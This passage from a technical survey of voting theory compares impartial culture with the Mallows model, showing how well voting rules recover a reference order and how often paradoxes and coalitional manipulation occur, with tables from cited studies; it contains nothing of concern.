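Simulation is a poor way to measure such rare events. Caizergues and colleagues drew 10,000 profiles for each electorate size, and the last candidate never won with 30 or more voters. Expanding the polynomial gives exact answers but soon becomes slow, taking over seven minutes for four candidates and 25 voters. The saddle-point formula takes less than a millisecond but is accurate only for large electorates. With 11 voters, it gives the last candidate a 2.4 percent chance of winning, when the exact figure is 1.0 percent.

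Under IC the saddle point lies exactly where every contest is even, so the exponential factor disappears and each candidate's chance of being the Condorcet winner has a positive limit. Caizergues and colleagues show that the gap to that limit includes a term proportional to 1/√n, which is negative for even electorates and zero for odd ones. With three candidates and an even number of voters, the term is about −0.4/√n, which puts each candidate's chance about 4 percentage points below the limit with 100 voters and 0.4 points below it with 10,000. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is why the odd electorates in the table are so close to the limit.

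### The jump at φ = 1

For a fixed number of voters, a's chance of being the Condorcet winner changes smoothly with φ. In the limit of large electorates, it is 1 for every φ below 1 and drops abruptly at φ = 1, to 30.4 percent with three candidates. Durand describes the same kind of transition in Williamson and Sargent's model, for the probability that a group of voters could get a winner they prefer by misreporting their rankings. Those curves are continuous for any finite electorate, but they become steeper as voters are added and approach a step function.

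Whether a given φ is "close to IC" therefore depends on the number of voters, n, roughly through (1 − φ)√n. The winner is about as uncertain with 51 voters at φ = 0.8 as with 1,001 at φ = 0.95, 10,001 at φ = 0.984 or a million at φ = 0.9984. Raising the number of voters from 51 to 10,001 while keeping φ at 0.8 turns an open contest into one whose result is practically certain in advance.

Comparing voting rules in such an electorate may not show how they differ. If every rule elects *a* in all 1,000 simulated profiles, then every rule elects the Condorcet winner each time, even one that counts only first places. Mousseau and colleagues warn that when two rules often agree under a culture, an experiment can produce similar results for both because of the culture rather than the problem under study.

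*Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020) examines how often a rule still finds the right winner if voters list only their top few candidates. In its Mallows simulations with seven candidates, all the rules always found the winner with 500 or more voters, though success rates were lower at φ = 0.8. At low dispersion, the leading candidate is so far ahead that almost any part of the ballot identifies them. The result is correct for those electorates, but it is weak evidence that short ballots would be enough in a close election.

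To make a test informative, we have to choose n and φ together so that candidate a wins often but not always. With φ = 0.8, this requires dozens of voters rather than thousands. For an electorate of 10,000, φ has to be well above 0.95.

Experiments can still be useful when the sincere winner is settled, for example to study whether a coalition could manipulate the result. In Williamson and Sargent's model with four candidates, Durand proves that if the favoured ranking's extra weight is positive but below 20 percent, a large plurality election has a near-certain sincere winner but is almost always open to manipulation by a coalition.

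## Which voting rules recover the reference order?

A large Mallows electorate elects the first candidate in the reference order under almost any common rule. If we treat the reference order as a true order of merit and each vote as a noisy estimate of it, we can test rules harder by measuring how much of the order each one recovers and how many votes it needs.

Under impartial culture (IC), the votes provide no evidence about the reference order, because all profiles are equally likely whichever order we suppose it to be. If someone picks a reference order at random, any rule that returns one ranking finds it with probability 1/m!, the same as a blind guess.

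### Why the Kemeny rule gives the best guess

The reference order most likely to have produced a set of n votes is their Kemeny ranking. Under a reference order r, the votes have probability φᴰ/Zⁿ, where D is again the total swap distance between r and the votes. Zⁿ is the same for every r and φ is below 1, so the probability is highest when D is smallest, and the Kemeny ranking is the order with the smallest D. We don't need to know φ to find it.

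Condorcet posed this problem in 1785 and solved it for two and three candidates. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, reconstructed the general solution, which turned out to be the rule that John Kemeny had proposed in 1959 for other reasons. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, illustrates it with one of Condorcet's own examples, in which 60 voters produce a majority cycle. They prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. If all six orders were equally plausible beforehand and φ is 0.8, the votes lead to these probabilities:

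| Possible true order | Total swap distance to the votes | Probability, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| b > c > a | 76 | 65% |
| a > b > c | 80 | 27% |
| b > a > c | 86 | 7% |
| c > a > b | 94 | 1% |
| c > b > a | 100 | 0.3% |
| a > c > b | 104 | 0.1% |

The Kemeny ranking breaks the cycle by reversing its weakest majority, a over b. It is the best guess at the reference order, but it would be wrong about one time in three.

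Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, for any number of voters, no voting rule has a higher worst-case chance of returning the exact reference order than Kemeny with random tie-breaking. A rule returns one ranking for each profile, so its average success over all m! possible reference orders is highest if it always returns the most likely one, as Kemeny does. Kemeny is also equally accurate for every reference order, so its worst case equals its average. Maximum-likelihood rules aren't always optimal, and the paper constructs a different noise model in which the maximum-likelihood rule needs more votes than another rule does.

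The Kemeny ranking can be hard to compute. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large profile, but Young calls the computation nearly trivial when there are six or fewer candidates.

### The candidate most likely to be best

A committee filling a single post needs the candidate most likely to be first in the true order, who may not be first in the most likely order. Each candidate's probability of being best is proportional to the sum of φᴰ over all the orders with that candidate on top.

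Condorcet used another example, with 81 voters, to attack the Borda rule. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, and Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. Peter is the Condorcet winner and tops the Kemeny ranking, but Paul wins under Borda by 109 points to 101. The two orders with Peter first have total distances of 73 and 130 from the voters' rankings, and the two with Paul first have 74 and 113.

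| Probability of being the best candidate | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 67% | 52% | 43% |
| Paul | 33% | 48% | 47% |
| Jack | almost 0 | almost 0 | 9% |

Peter's best order has one fewer disagreement with the votes than Paul's, which makes it only slightly more likely when φ is close to 1. Paul's other order fits the votes much better than Peter's other order, so Paul overtakes Peter when φ rises above about 0.942.

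The same thing happens with any number of candidates. If φ = 1 − x for a tiny x, then φᴰ is approximately 1 − xD, so a candidate is likeliest to be the best if the orders that rank it first have the smallest total distance from the votes. Pairs that don't include the candidate add the same amount to this total for every candidate, since half of the orders put each such pair one way and half the other. The rest of the total comes from voters ranking someone else above the candidate, which happens least often for the Borda winner.

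Young's 1988 paper makes this point against Condorcet, who had assumed that a Condorcet winner is always the candidate most likely to be best. When voters are very accurate (φ close enough to 0), the candidate most likely to be best under the Mallows model always tops a Kemeny ranking. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* reports that Young had instead concluded it is the MaxiMin winner, the candidate with the strongest worst head-to-head contest. Elkind and Shah think that his calculation allowed the true order itself to contain cycles. They credit the Kemeny result, and a proof of the Borda result, to Procaccia, Reddi and Shah's *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012), which also shows that finding the candidate most likely to be best is NP-hard in general.

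The Borda rule does better only under narrow conditions. In Condorcet's example, voters would have to get a comparison right less than 51.5 percent of the time, and they appear to be more accurate than that. Their rankings are on average 0.90 swaps from the Kemeny ranking, as we would expect at φ = 0.5, where Peter is twice as likely as Paul to be the best. The range of conditions that favors Borda also shrinks as the electorate grows. With 8,100 voters in the same proportions, Paul would be the better choice only for φ above 0.9994.

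### Rules that suit other kinds of noise

Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, asked the reverse question of whether each common voting rule is the maximum-likelihood rule for some noise model. They considered only noise models in which voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. Without independence, the question is trivial because we can build a noise model to fit any rule.

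Every rule that awards points by position is a maximum likelihood estimator under some model of voter noise, both for finding the winner and for finding the whole ranking. For the winner, Conitzer and Sandholm use a model in which each extra point a vote gives the true best candidate doubles that vote's probability. With three candidates and Borda points, voters then put the best candidate first, second or third with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. These are exactly the Mallows probabilities for the top candidate at φ = 0.5, but voters in Conitzer and Sandholm's model rank the remaining candidates at random, while Mallows voters also tend to agree on those. Borda is therefore the right rule when voters have some information about which candidate is best but none about how the others compare.

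To show that a rule fails, they split the electorate. If a reference order (or a winner) is the likeliest explanation of one group's votes and also of another group's, it must be the likeliest explanation of all the votes together. Instant-runoff voting fails this test for winners:

| | First group | Second group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| a > c > b | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| b > a > c | 6 | 3 | 9 |
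| c > a > b | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Winner | a | a | b or c |

In each group, a survives the first round and wins the second. In the combined electorate, a has eight first places and b and c have nine each, so a is eliminated in the first round. Instant-runoff voting therefore fails the test for winners, but it passes for whole rankings if we rank candidates in reverse order of elimination. Copeland and MaxiMin fail for both winners and rankings.

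Whether Kemeny is the maximum-likelihood rule also depends on the kind of noise. Some models, including the general version of Mallows's 1957 model, assume that voters compare two candidates more accurately the further apart the candidates are in the true order. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* shows that the maximum-likelihood rule under this assumption is not Kemeny and doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner.

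### How many votes each rule needs

Caragiannis and colleagues consider maximum likelihood too strict a standard, since each noise model has only one maximum-likelihood rule. They instead measure how many votes a rule needs to return the whole reference order with a chosen probability, 1 − ε. Copeland does very well by this measure, although it isn't the maximum-likelihood rule for any independent noise.

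Like Kemeny, it is consistent with pairwise majorities, meaning that whenever the majority preferences on all pairs fit together into one ranking, it returns that ranking. For a fixed φ, every such rule needs a number of votes n that grows only with ln(m/ε), where m is the number of candidates and ε is the permitted risk of error. The probability that the majority on any given pair goes against the reference order falls exponentially in n, and there are only m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so a modest increase in n makes up for a large increase in m.

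Under any rule, the number of voters needed (n) grows at least logarithmically with the number of candidates (m). The reference order has m − 1 neighbours, the rankings one adjacent swap away, and a profile is at most 1/φⁿ times as likely under any of them as under the reference order. Suppose a rule returns each neighbour with probability at least 1 − ε when that neighbour is the true order. When the reference order is true, the rule must then return each neighbour with probability at least φⁿ(1 − ε). Its total error probability is therefore at least (m − 1) × φⁿ × (1 − ε), which is small only if n grows with ln m.

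Plurality needs far more votes. The approximate numbers for recovering the whole order 99 percent of the time at φ = 0.5 are:

| Candidates | Rules consistent with pairwise majorities | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 110 |
| 5 | 70 | 510 |
| 10 | 80 | 17,000 |
| 20 | 90 | 17 million |

Plurality can rank the last two candidates only by their first-place votes, and each step down the reference order multiplies a candidate's chance of coming first by φ. With φ = 1/2, one of the last two comes first about once in 340 votes when there are ten candidates, and about once in 350,000 when there are 20. Until that happens, both have zero first-place votes and plurality cannot order them. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the number of votes plurality needs grows at least in proportion to (1/φ)ᵐ, so at φ = 1/2 this lower bound doubles with every added candidate.

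Plurality fails to rank the losers correctly, but it finds the first candidate in the reference order fairly easily at φ = 0.5. The result therefore matters much more for tasks such as ranking search results than for electing a president.

Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, prove that if voters approve their top k candidates, the number of votes needed still grows exponentially for every fixed k. Approvals mostly separate candidates near position k, since voters almost always approve those well above it and almost never those well below. Caragiannis and Micha also show that polynomial growth is enough if each voter instead approves a random number of top candidates. That makes sense because when every number from 1 to m − 1 is equally likely, a candidate's expected approvals are proportional to its Borda score.

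For Borda, Caragiannis and colleagues prove only that a number of votes proportional to m² ln(m/ε) is enough. Their proof allows for a single ballot placing two neighbours in the reference order almost m places apart, which hardly ever happens at a fixed φ. *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings* (2024) reduces the requirement to the same logarithmic growth as for Kemeny. The older bound therefore doesn't show that Borda needs more votes than Kemeny.

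All of these growth rates hold φ fixed, so each added candidate is weaker than the rest, which causes the exponential gap between plurality and rules based on pairwise majorities. If we hold the normalised dispersion (norm-φ) fixed instead, the gap is much smaller. Neighbouring candidates become harder to tell apart, so rules based on pairwise majorities need votes roughly in proportion to m². The last candidates also get more first places than they do with φ fixed, and plurality needs votes roughly in proportion to m³ (ignoring logarithmic factors in both cases).

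With enough votes, Kemeny, Copeland, Borda and plurality all recover the reference order. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that this holds for any noise model, not just Mallows, in which rankings become less likely as their swap distance from the reference order grows. It also holds if we measure distance by the footrule. They cite experiments by Mao and colleagues in which people's errors looked very different from Mallows noise, so the number of votes needed is less certain. The result assumes that voters rank independently, which Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, call unrealistic where voters influence one another. A thousand voters who copy ten opinion leaders provide about as much evidence as ten votes.

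### What if there is no true order?

One objection is that political preferences are not estimates of anything. A voter who wants lower taxes and one who wants better hospitals may both understand the candidates perfectly and still rank them differently. In a 1994 paper, Young takes this objection seriously but thinks it applies less widely than most social choice theorists assume. People often agree on the goal and disagree about the means, as when a central bank's board votes on interest rates or citizens compare policies for reducing crime.

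When voters' values differ, Young defends the Kemeny ranking as a compromise. It is a kind of median because it minimises the total distance to the voters' rankings, and this defence doesn't assume a true order. Young prefers it to the mean, which minimises the total squared distance and gives extra weight to voters far from everyone else. In one example, 21 of 41 voters hold a > b > c, and Kemeny returns that ranking. The mean is b > a > c, mainly because 11 voters hold c > b > a. This argument supports the Kemeny rule, but without a true order it is unclear what it would mean for a rule to "recover" anything.

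We can read the reference order as a tendency in the population. Under a Mallows model with φ below 1, it is the order that majorities of the whole population would produce. A rule recovers it if a sample of voters gives the same result as the whole population would, whether or not that result is good.

Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, tested this with real preferences. They treated each of eight national election surveys from the United States, Germany and France as a population. Each survey covered three candidates or parties. They drew 10,000 random samples at each of several sample sizes and compared the majority preferences in each sample with those in the full survey.

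| Survey | Sample size | Majority cycle | Correct winner | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1996 | 20 | under 1% | 86% | 58% |
| United States, 1996 | 101 | almost 0 | over 99% | 92% |
| Germany, 1976 | 3 | 2% | 46% | 11% |
| Germany, 1976 | 500 | almost 0 | 66% | 65% |
| Germany, 1976 | 2,000 | almost 0 | 81% | 81% |
| French Communists, 1988 | 3 | almost 0 | over 99% | 77% |

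In every survey, a sample was more likely to produce a consistent but wrong majority order than a cycle. The same is true of Mallows electorates. With three voters, three candidates and φ = 0.5, majorities form a cycle 3 percent of the time and a wrong order 48 percent of the time. Studies that count only cycles therefore miss most of the cases where a small electorate misrepresents the population.

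Regenwetter and colleagues trace the differences between surveys to the closest head-to-head contest. In Germany in 1976, the Social Democrats led the Christian Democrats by only two percentage points. In a Mallows model, the higher-ranked of two neighbours in the reference order has the same lead when φ is about 0.96. The formula for a beating b then gives that candidate an 81 percent chance of winning among 2,000 voters, the same as in the survey. But only 8 percent of the German respondents held the majority order, whereas at least one voter in six holds the reference order in a Mallows population with three candidates. The model therefore fits the closest contest but not the electorate as a whole.

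In all eight surveys, large enough samples recovered the majority order. Under impartial culture, no sample with an odd number of voters represents the population correctly, because it can't reproduce the population's ties.

Someone with a single set of real ballots doesn't know a true order or the population's order. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) examines how consistent a rule's results are across separate groups of voters. In its simulations with ten candidates, which include Mallows votes, greater disagreement between the groups' results was associated with greater distance from the reference order. Consistency is only a partial guide, though, because a rule that always ranks the candidates alphabetically is perfectly consistent.

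## How do paradoxes and manipulation differ between the two cultures?

A voting rule can fail even when there is no true order to recover. It may elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest, change its winner when a loser withdraws, or give a voter a better result for not voting. These failures are usually more common under impartial culture (IC) than under the Mallows model. The rule that fails least often also sometimes differs between the two models, which matters more to someone choosing a rule.

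### Two paradoxes about losing candidates

The Condorcet loser paradox occurs when a voting rule elects a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every rival head to head. The agenda contraction paradox occurs when removing one or more losing candidates changes the result.

Both occur under plurality in the nine-voter profile from the first section, where four voters rank a > b > c, three rank c > b > a and two rank b > c > a. Plurality elects a, although the other five voters prefer both b and c to a. If c withdraws, c's three voters move to b, who then beats a by five to four.

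Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016), in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, measured how often both paradoxes occur under five cultures. Three are IC, impartial anonymous culture (IAC) and the Mallows model with φ = 0.8, a value they chose to make voters fairly unreliable and paradoxes more likely. The fourth is an urn model in which each ranking drawn goes back into the urn with ten extra copies, so later voters tend to repeat earlier ones. The fifth is a spatial model that places voters and candidates at random in a square, where voters prefer nearer candidates. Each data point uses 100,000 to a million simulated profiles.

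The Condorcet loser paradox is very rare under Condorcet extensions. It can affect MaxiMin, for example, but only with at least four candidates and no Condorcet winner. The highest rate in any simulation was 2.2 percent, for MaxiMin with three voters under IAC. With 50 or 51 voters and four candidates, MaxiMin's rate was highest under IC, at about 0.25 percent, and lowest in the spatial model.

Agenda contraction is much more common. The table gives the results for four candidates and the number of cases in two collections of real preferences. Brandt and colleagues took 314 profiles of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The Netflix data consist of about 11 million four-candidate elections that other researchers built from film ratings.

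| Rule | Highest rate under IC, up to 1,000 voters | Rate under IAC, 1,000 voters | PrefLib cases | Netflix cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 59% | about 34% | 17 | at least 54,620 |
| Copeland | 58% | about 8% | 3 | 4,400 |
| MaxiMin | 23% | about 16% | 1 | 18,470 |

The pattern of majorities explains the rates for MaxiMin and Copeland. A Condorcet winner is still the Condorcet winner after some losers leave, so when there is one, removing losers can't change the winner under a Condorcet extension. When there is no Condorcet winner, a single winner always loses head-to-head to some other candidate, who wins if everyone except those two is removed. In a large electorate MaxiMin nearly always has a single winner, so its failure rate is the share of elections without a Condorcet winner. For four candidates, that share is about 16 percent under IAC and 17.5 percent under IC.

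Copeland does better in large electorates because it often produces a tie. In about half of the large IAC elections without a Condorcet winner, three candidates form a cycle and each beat the fourth. Copeland elects all three, and removing the fourth doesn't change the result. Copeland's peak of 58 percent occurs in small electorates with an even number of voters, where head-to-head ties are common.

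Under the Mallows model, the failure rates for all these rules approach zero as the number of voters grows. A large Mallows electorate elects the first candidate in the reference order, who also wins among any smaller set of candidates that includes them. Under the spatial model, the rates for the Condorcet extensions also approach zero, but Borda's stays above 20 percent even in large electorates. Borda's good performance under Mallows therefore depends on the particular way Mallows voters agree.

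Of the 11 million Netflix elections, only 54,650 had no Condorcet winner. MaxiMin failed in about a third of those. That is 0.17 percent of all the elections, roughly a hundredth of its failure rate in large IC electorates. The other two thirds probably lacked a Condorcet winner only because of an exact tie. The table's figure for Borda covers only elections without a Condorcet winner, so the true number could be much higher. Brandt and colleagues found that the Condorcet extensions they studied never elected a Condorcet loser in either collection, although plurality elected one in 12 of the 314 PrefLib profiles.

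### When staying at home pays

The no-show paradox occurs when a voter gets a better result by abstaining than by voting sincerely. Every Condorcet extension can produce it if there are enough candidates and voters. Black's rule, for instance, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Take eight voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | b > a > c |
| 3 | a > c > b |
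| 1 | c > b > a |

Here b beats a by five to three but ties with c, so there is no Condorcet winner. Under Borda, a wins with 10 points, against 9 for b and 5 for c. If the last voter abstains, b beats both rivals by four to three and becomes the Condorcet winner. That voter prefers b to a, so voting made the result worse for them.

Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019), in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions*, compared six rules under the same five cultures, with a million profiles per data point. Besides Black, MaxiMin and Copeland, they included three rules:

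- Baldwin removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores and repeats.
- Nanson removes every candidate whose Borda score is average or lower, and repeats.
- Tideman adds up the margins of each candidate's defeats and elects the candidate with the smallest total.

The table gives the highest percentage of profiles with a no-show paradox at any electorate size they simulated, for 4 and 30 candidates:

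| Rule | IC, 4 | Mallows, 4 | Spatial, 4 | IC, 30 | Mallows, 30 | Spatial, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.9 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| Tideman | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| MaxiMin | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 28.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Copeland | 7.0 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 31.2 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Nanson | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 34.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Baldwin | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 35.4 | 5.7 | 2.5 |

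With four candidates, every rule has a higher rate under IC than under Mallows, but the rules rank in nearly the same order. Tideman and MaxiMin do best and Copeland does worst under both. With 30 candidates, Black is the best of the six rules under IC and the worst under Mallows.

Black's rule does well under IC because IC electorates are so disordered. Borda never rewards abstention, so Black's rule can fail only if the missing ballot creates or removes a Condorcet winner. With 30 candidates and few voters, IC profiles are seldom close to having a Condorcet winner, and without one, Black's rule elects the Borda winner. Mallows voters agree more, so in more profiles a single ballot decides whether a Condorcet winner exists.

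The two cultures order the rules differently in nine of the 15 pairs, so Brandt and colleagues slightly overstate the difference when they describe the order as roughly reversed. Five of those nine pairs involve Black, and the other five rules keep their relative order in six of their ten pairs.

All these percentages are peaks, reached in small electorates of 22 to 51 voters under IC and 3 to 17 under Mallows. As the electorate grows, one ballot matters less. Under IAC, with a fixed number of candidates, the rate falls at least as fast as 1/n, and Brandt and colleagues expect similar behaviour under any reasonable culture.

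With 30 candidates, IAC and the urn model give practically the same results as IC, because there are about 2.7 × 10³² possible rankings and ten extra copies of one of them make no visible difference. Choosing the urn model for its greater realism therefore has practically no effect with this many candidates.

The paradox is rare in real profiles. Among 315 profiles from PrefLib, Brandt and colleagues found two cases for Black, one each for Copeland, Baldwin and Nanson, and none for MaxiMin or Tideman. These are too few cases to rank the rules by how often the paradox occurs.

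### Does the fixed dispersion distort this comparison?

If φ stays at 0.8 while the number of candidates rises from 4 to 30, voters agree much more. The normalised dispersion (norm-φ), which measures disagreement relative to impartial culture, falls from 0.84 to 0.41. Keeping norm-φ at 0.84 with 30 candidates requires a φ of about 0.956. With four candidates, a norm-φ of 0.41 corresponds to a φ of only about 0.38.

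The peak rate for MaxiMin is twice as high under IC as under Mallows with four candidates, and nine times as high with 30. Part of this widening gap comes from the dispersion, because the Mallows electorate with 30 candidates is also further from IC. At φ = 0.956, the rates for 30 candidates would probably be closer to the IC rates.

The spatial model gives us an indirect check because it has no dispersion to hold fixed. Each added candidate has a random position, so the share of pairs on which two voters disagree stays the same on average. The rate for MaxiMin still rises from 0.1 to 2.3 percent, so extra candidates make the paradox more common even when average agreement does not change. With 30 candidates, the six rules also fall in the same order as under Mallows. Four of them are too close in the spatial model for their order to mean much, but Copeland and Black are clearly the worst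 two. The poor result for Black is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the fixed φ. A direct test would repeat the Mallows simulation with 30 candidates at φ = 0.956.

### Manipulation by a coalition

A profile is open to coalitional manipulation if some group of voters could change their ballots, while everyone else votes sincerely, and elect a candidate they all prefer to the sincere winner. The nine-voter profile is an example under plurality. The five voters who prefer b to a can all vote for b, who then beats a by five to four.

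IC is a poor culture for comparing how manipulable rules are. In large IC electorates, the share of manipulable profiles tends to 100 percent for plurality, MaxiMin and several other rules, so they all look equally manipulable. Durand instead used Williamson and Sargent's model, now called the perturbed culture. Each voter holds the reference order with probability θ (theta), the concentration, and otherwise draws a ranking under IC.

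Each rule that Durand studied has a critical concentration. In a large electorate, a coalition can almost always succeed if θ is below this value and almost never if θ is above it. For plurality, the calculation is short. The first candidate in the reference order, a, gets a share θ + (1 − θ)/m of first places. The voters who prefer some rival b to a make up (1 − θ)/2 of the electorate. If they all vote for b, they win when

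(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m, which is the same as θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2)

With three candidates, the critical value is 1/7, or 14.3 percent. At θ = 0.1, a has 40 percent of first places and the coalition has 45 percent of the voters, so the coalition wins. At θ = 0.2, a has 47 percent and the coalition has 40 percent, so the coalition loses.

The coalition has a harder task in a two-round election. A majority prefers a to b, so b would lose to a in the second round. The coalition must therefore keep a out of that round by getting both b and another candidate ahead of a in the first.

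In a large perturbed-culture electorate, instant-runoff voting almost always resists coalitions at any θ above zero. One candidate, a, is almost always a Super Condorcet Winner, which means that a has an above-average share of first places whichever other candidates remain. To elect b instead, a coalition of voters who prefer b to a would have to make a finish last in some round while b is still in the race. Every voter whose sincere ballot counts for a in that round prefers a to b, so the coalition can't take any of these votes away. They keep a's share above average, so a can't finish last.

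*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* extends the calculation to the other standard rules for ranked ballots. The critical concentrations for some of them are below, and lower values are better:

| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round | 0 | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| MaxiMin | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Kemeny, Baldwin, Nanson | 14.3% | 20.0% | 22.9% |
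| Plurality | 14.3% | 23.1% | 28.6% |
| Black | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Borda | 25.0% | 50.0% | 72.7% |

Durand tested instant-runoff on two datasets, one built from Netflix ratings and one from political elections collected by FairVote. In each, no coalition could manipulate instant-runoff in about 96 percent of the profiles. A Super Condorcet Winner was present in 94 percent of the Netflix profiles and 96 percent of the FairVote ones, which accounts for nearly all of these cases. In the follow-up paper, the critical concentrations also predicted the order of most other rules with five candidates in both datasets. The FairVote evidence is weaker than its 10,044 profiles suggest, because they are slightly altered versions of only 162 elections, with incomplete ballots filled in at random.

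### How the perturbed culture differs from Mallows

The perturbed culture favours exactly one ranking and treats all the others alike. Under the Mallows model, rankings close to the reference order are also more likely. The difference is visible if we choose θ so that a gets the same share of first places in both, here with four candidates:

| | Perturbed culture, θ = 0.118 | Mallows, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
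| First places for a, b, c, d | 34%, 22%, 22%, 22% | 34%, 27%, 22%, 17% |
| Last places for a, b, c, d | 22%, 22%, 22%, 34% | 17%, 22%, 27%, 34% |
| Voters who put a above b, c, d | 56%, 56%, 56% | 56%, 59%, 63% |

In the perturbed culture, a, b and c come last equally often. The veto rule elects the candidate with the fewest last places, so it doesn't separate them, and its critical concentration is 100 percent. Durand suggests that the Mallows model may be better suited to veto-based rules, although the mathematics is harder.

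Instant-runoff keeps its advantage under the Mallows model because large electorates there also almost always have a Super Condorcet Winner. Durand also reports a preliminary analysis with the same result.

For Mallows voters, the strongest coalition under plurality consists of those who prefer b, the second candidate in the reference order, to a. They make up φ/(1 + φ) of a large electorate, and they win if this share is larger than a's share of first places, 1/(1 + φ + … + φᵐ⁻¹).

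Under MaxiMin, the coalition ranks b first and puts the third candidate, c, above a. Then only the voters who rank a above both b and c, a share of 1/(1 + φ + φ²), still put a above c. The coalition wins if φ/(1 + φ) exceeds this share, which happens when φ² + φ³ > 1, or φ is above 0.755. The number of candidates makes no difference as long as there are at least three.

Under Borda, the coalition ranks b first and a last. It wins if (m − 1)φ is greater than the average number of places between a and b on a sincere ballot, counting neighbours as one place apart.

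| Rule | φ above which a coalition almost always succeeds, 3 candidates | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | none below 1 | none below 1 | none below 1 |
| MaxiMin | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| Plurality | 0.755 | 0.652 | 0.620 |
| Borda | 0.657 | 0.377 | 0.127 |

These four rules rank in the same order as in the perturbed culture, including the tie between MaxiMin and plurality with three candidates. The thresholds are harder to compare across different numbers of candidates. As a normalised dispersion, MaxiMin's threshold falls from 0.83 with three candidates to 0.64 with ten, although it looks constant before normalisation.

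At φ = 0.8, the value used in both simulation studies by Brandt and colleagues, large electorates are free of agenda contraction and no-show paradoxes, but a coalition can almost always overturn the result under plurality, MaxiMin and Borda. As voters agree more, some failures therefore disappear much sooner than others. But the coalitions in these calculations are huge. At φ = 0.8, the one supporting b includes 44 percent of all voters, who would have to coordinate without a's supporters responding.

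### Small coalitions with incomplete information

Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, studied a more modest threat under the Mallows model itself. Ten manipulators want a particular candidate to win a Borda election with six candidates. They know the culture but not the actual ballots, so they choose the votes that succeed most often across simulated profiles. The table gives the chance that they change the result in favour of their candidate:

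| Sincere voters | IC, any candidate | φ = 0.8, second in the reference order | φ = 0.8, third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 68% | 41% |
| 200 | 34% | 41% | 7% |
| 300 | 26% | 25% | 1% |
| 400 | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| 600 | 17% | 5% | 0% |

With 100 or 200 sincere voters, manipulators who support the second candidate do better under Mallows than under IC, so IC is not the worst case here. At φ = 0.8, each sincere voter gives the first candidate an average lead of 0.25 Borda points over the second. Ten manipulators who rank the second candidate first and the first candidate last can make up 50 points, which is the expected lead with 200 voters. They can usually close the gap in smaller electorates, but the lead grows in proportion to the number of voters and soon becomes too large to overcome in larger ones. Under IC, no candidate has an expected lead, so the manipulators' chances decline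 more slowly as the electorate grows.

Lu and colleagues also measured the harm by how much lower the new winner's Borda score was than the old winner's, counting only sincere voters. With 100 voters, the average loss was about 4 percent of the original winner's score when the manipulators supported the second candidate at φ = 0.8, and about 2 percent under IC. They conclude that manipulation can be likely and still do little damage. This holds if welfare is measured by Borda scores, but a voter who cares only whether the rightful candidate wins would not consider the damage small.

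### Margins of victory

We can also test how secure a result is by counting how many head-to-head contests have to change before a winner loses. Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2020), in *Margin of Victory in Tournaments*, call this number the margin of victory. They apply it to rules that depend only on who wins each contest. These rules often return several winners, and the margins help to choose among them. One such rule elects the Copeland winners, and another elects the top cycle, the smallest group of candidates who all beat everyone outside it.

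A margin in this sense doesn't measure how much voters agree. If the majorities follow the reference order, as they do in a large Mallows electorate, a beats everyone and b beats everyone except a. Reversing the contest between a and b makes b the Condorcet winner, so a's margin is 1 under any Condorcet extension of this kind, even if a beats b by a million votes.

The margins are much larger if each contest is an independent coin toss, as Brill and colleagues prove for the top cycle. With many candidates, nearly all of them are then in the top cycle. The way to remove a candidate with the fewest reversals is either to reverse all of that candidate's wins or to reverse all of some rival's defeats, which makes the rival a Condorcet winner. Contests under IC aren't independent, but they are just as evenly balanced.

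In their Mallows experiment, Brill and colleagues used φ = 0.95, 51 voters and between 5 and 30 candidates. With 51 voters at this φ, a majority prefers the first candidate in the reference order to the second only 57 percent of the time, so the majorities are far from settled. This φ also makes the comparison across numbers of candidates more even than φ = 0.8 would, because norm-φ falls only from 0.96 with 5 candidates to 0.82 with 30, whereas at φ = 0.8 it would fall below a half.

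## What changes when voters do not share one reference order?

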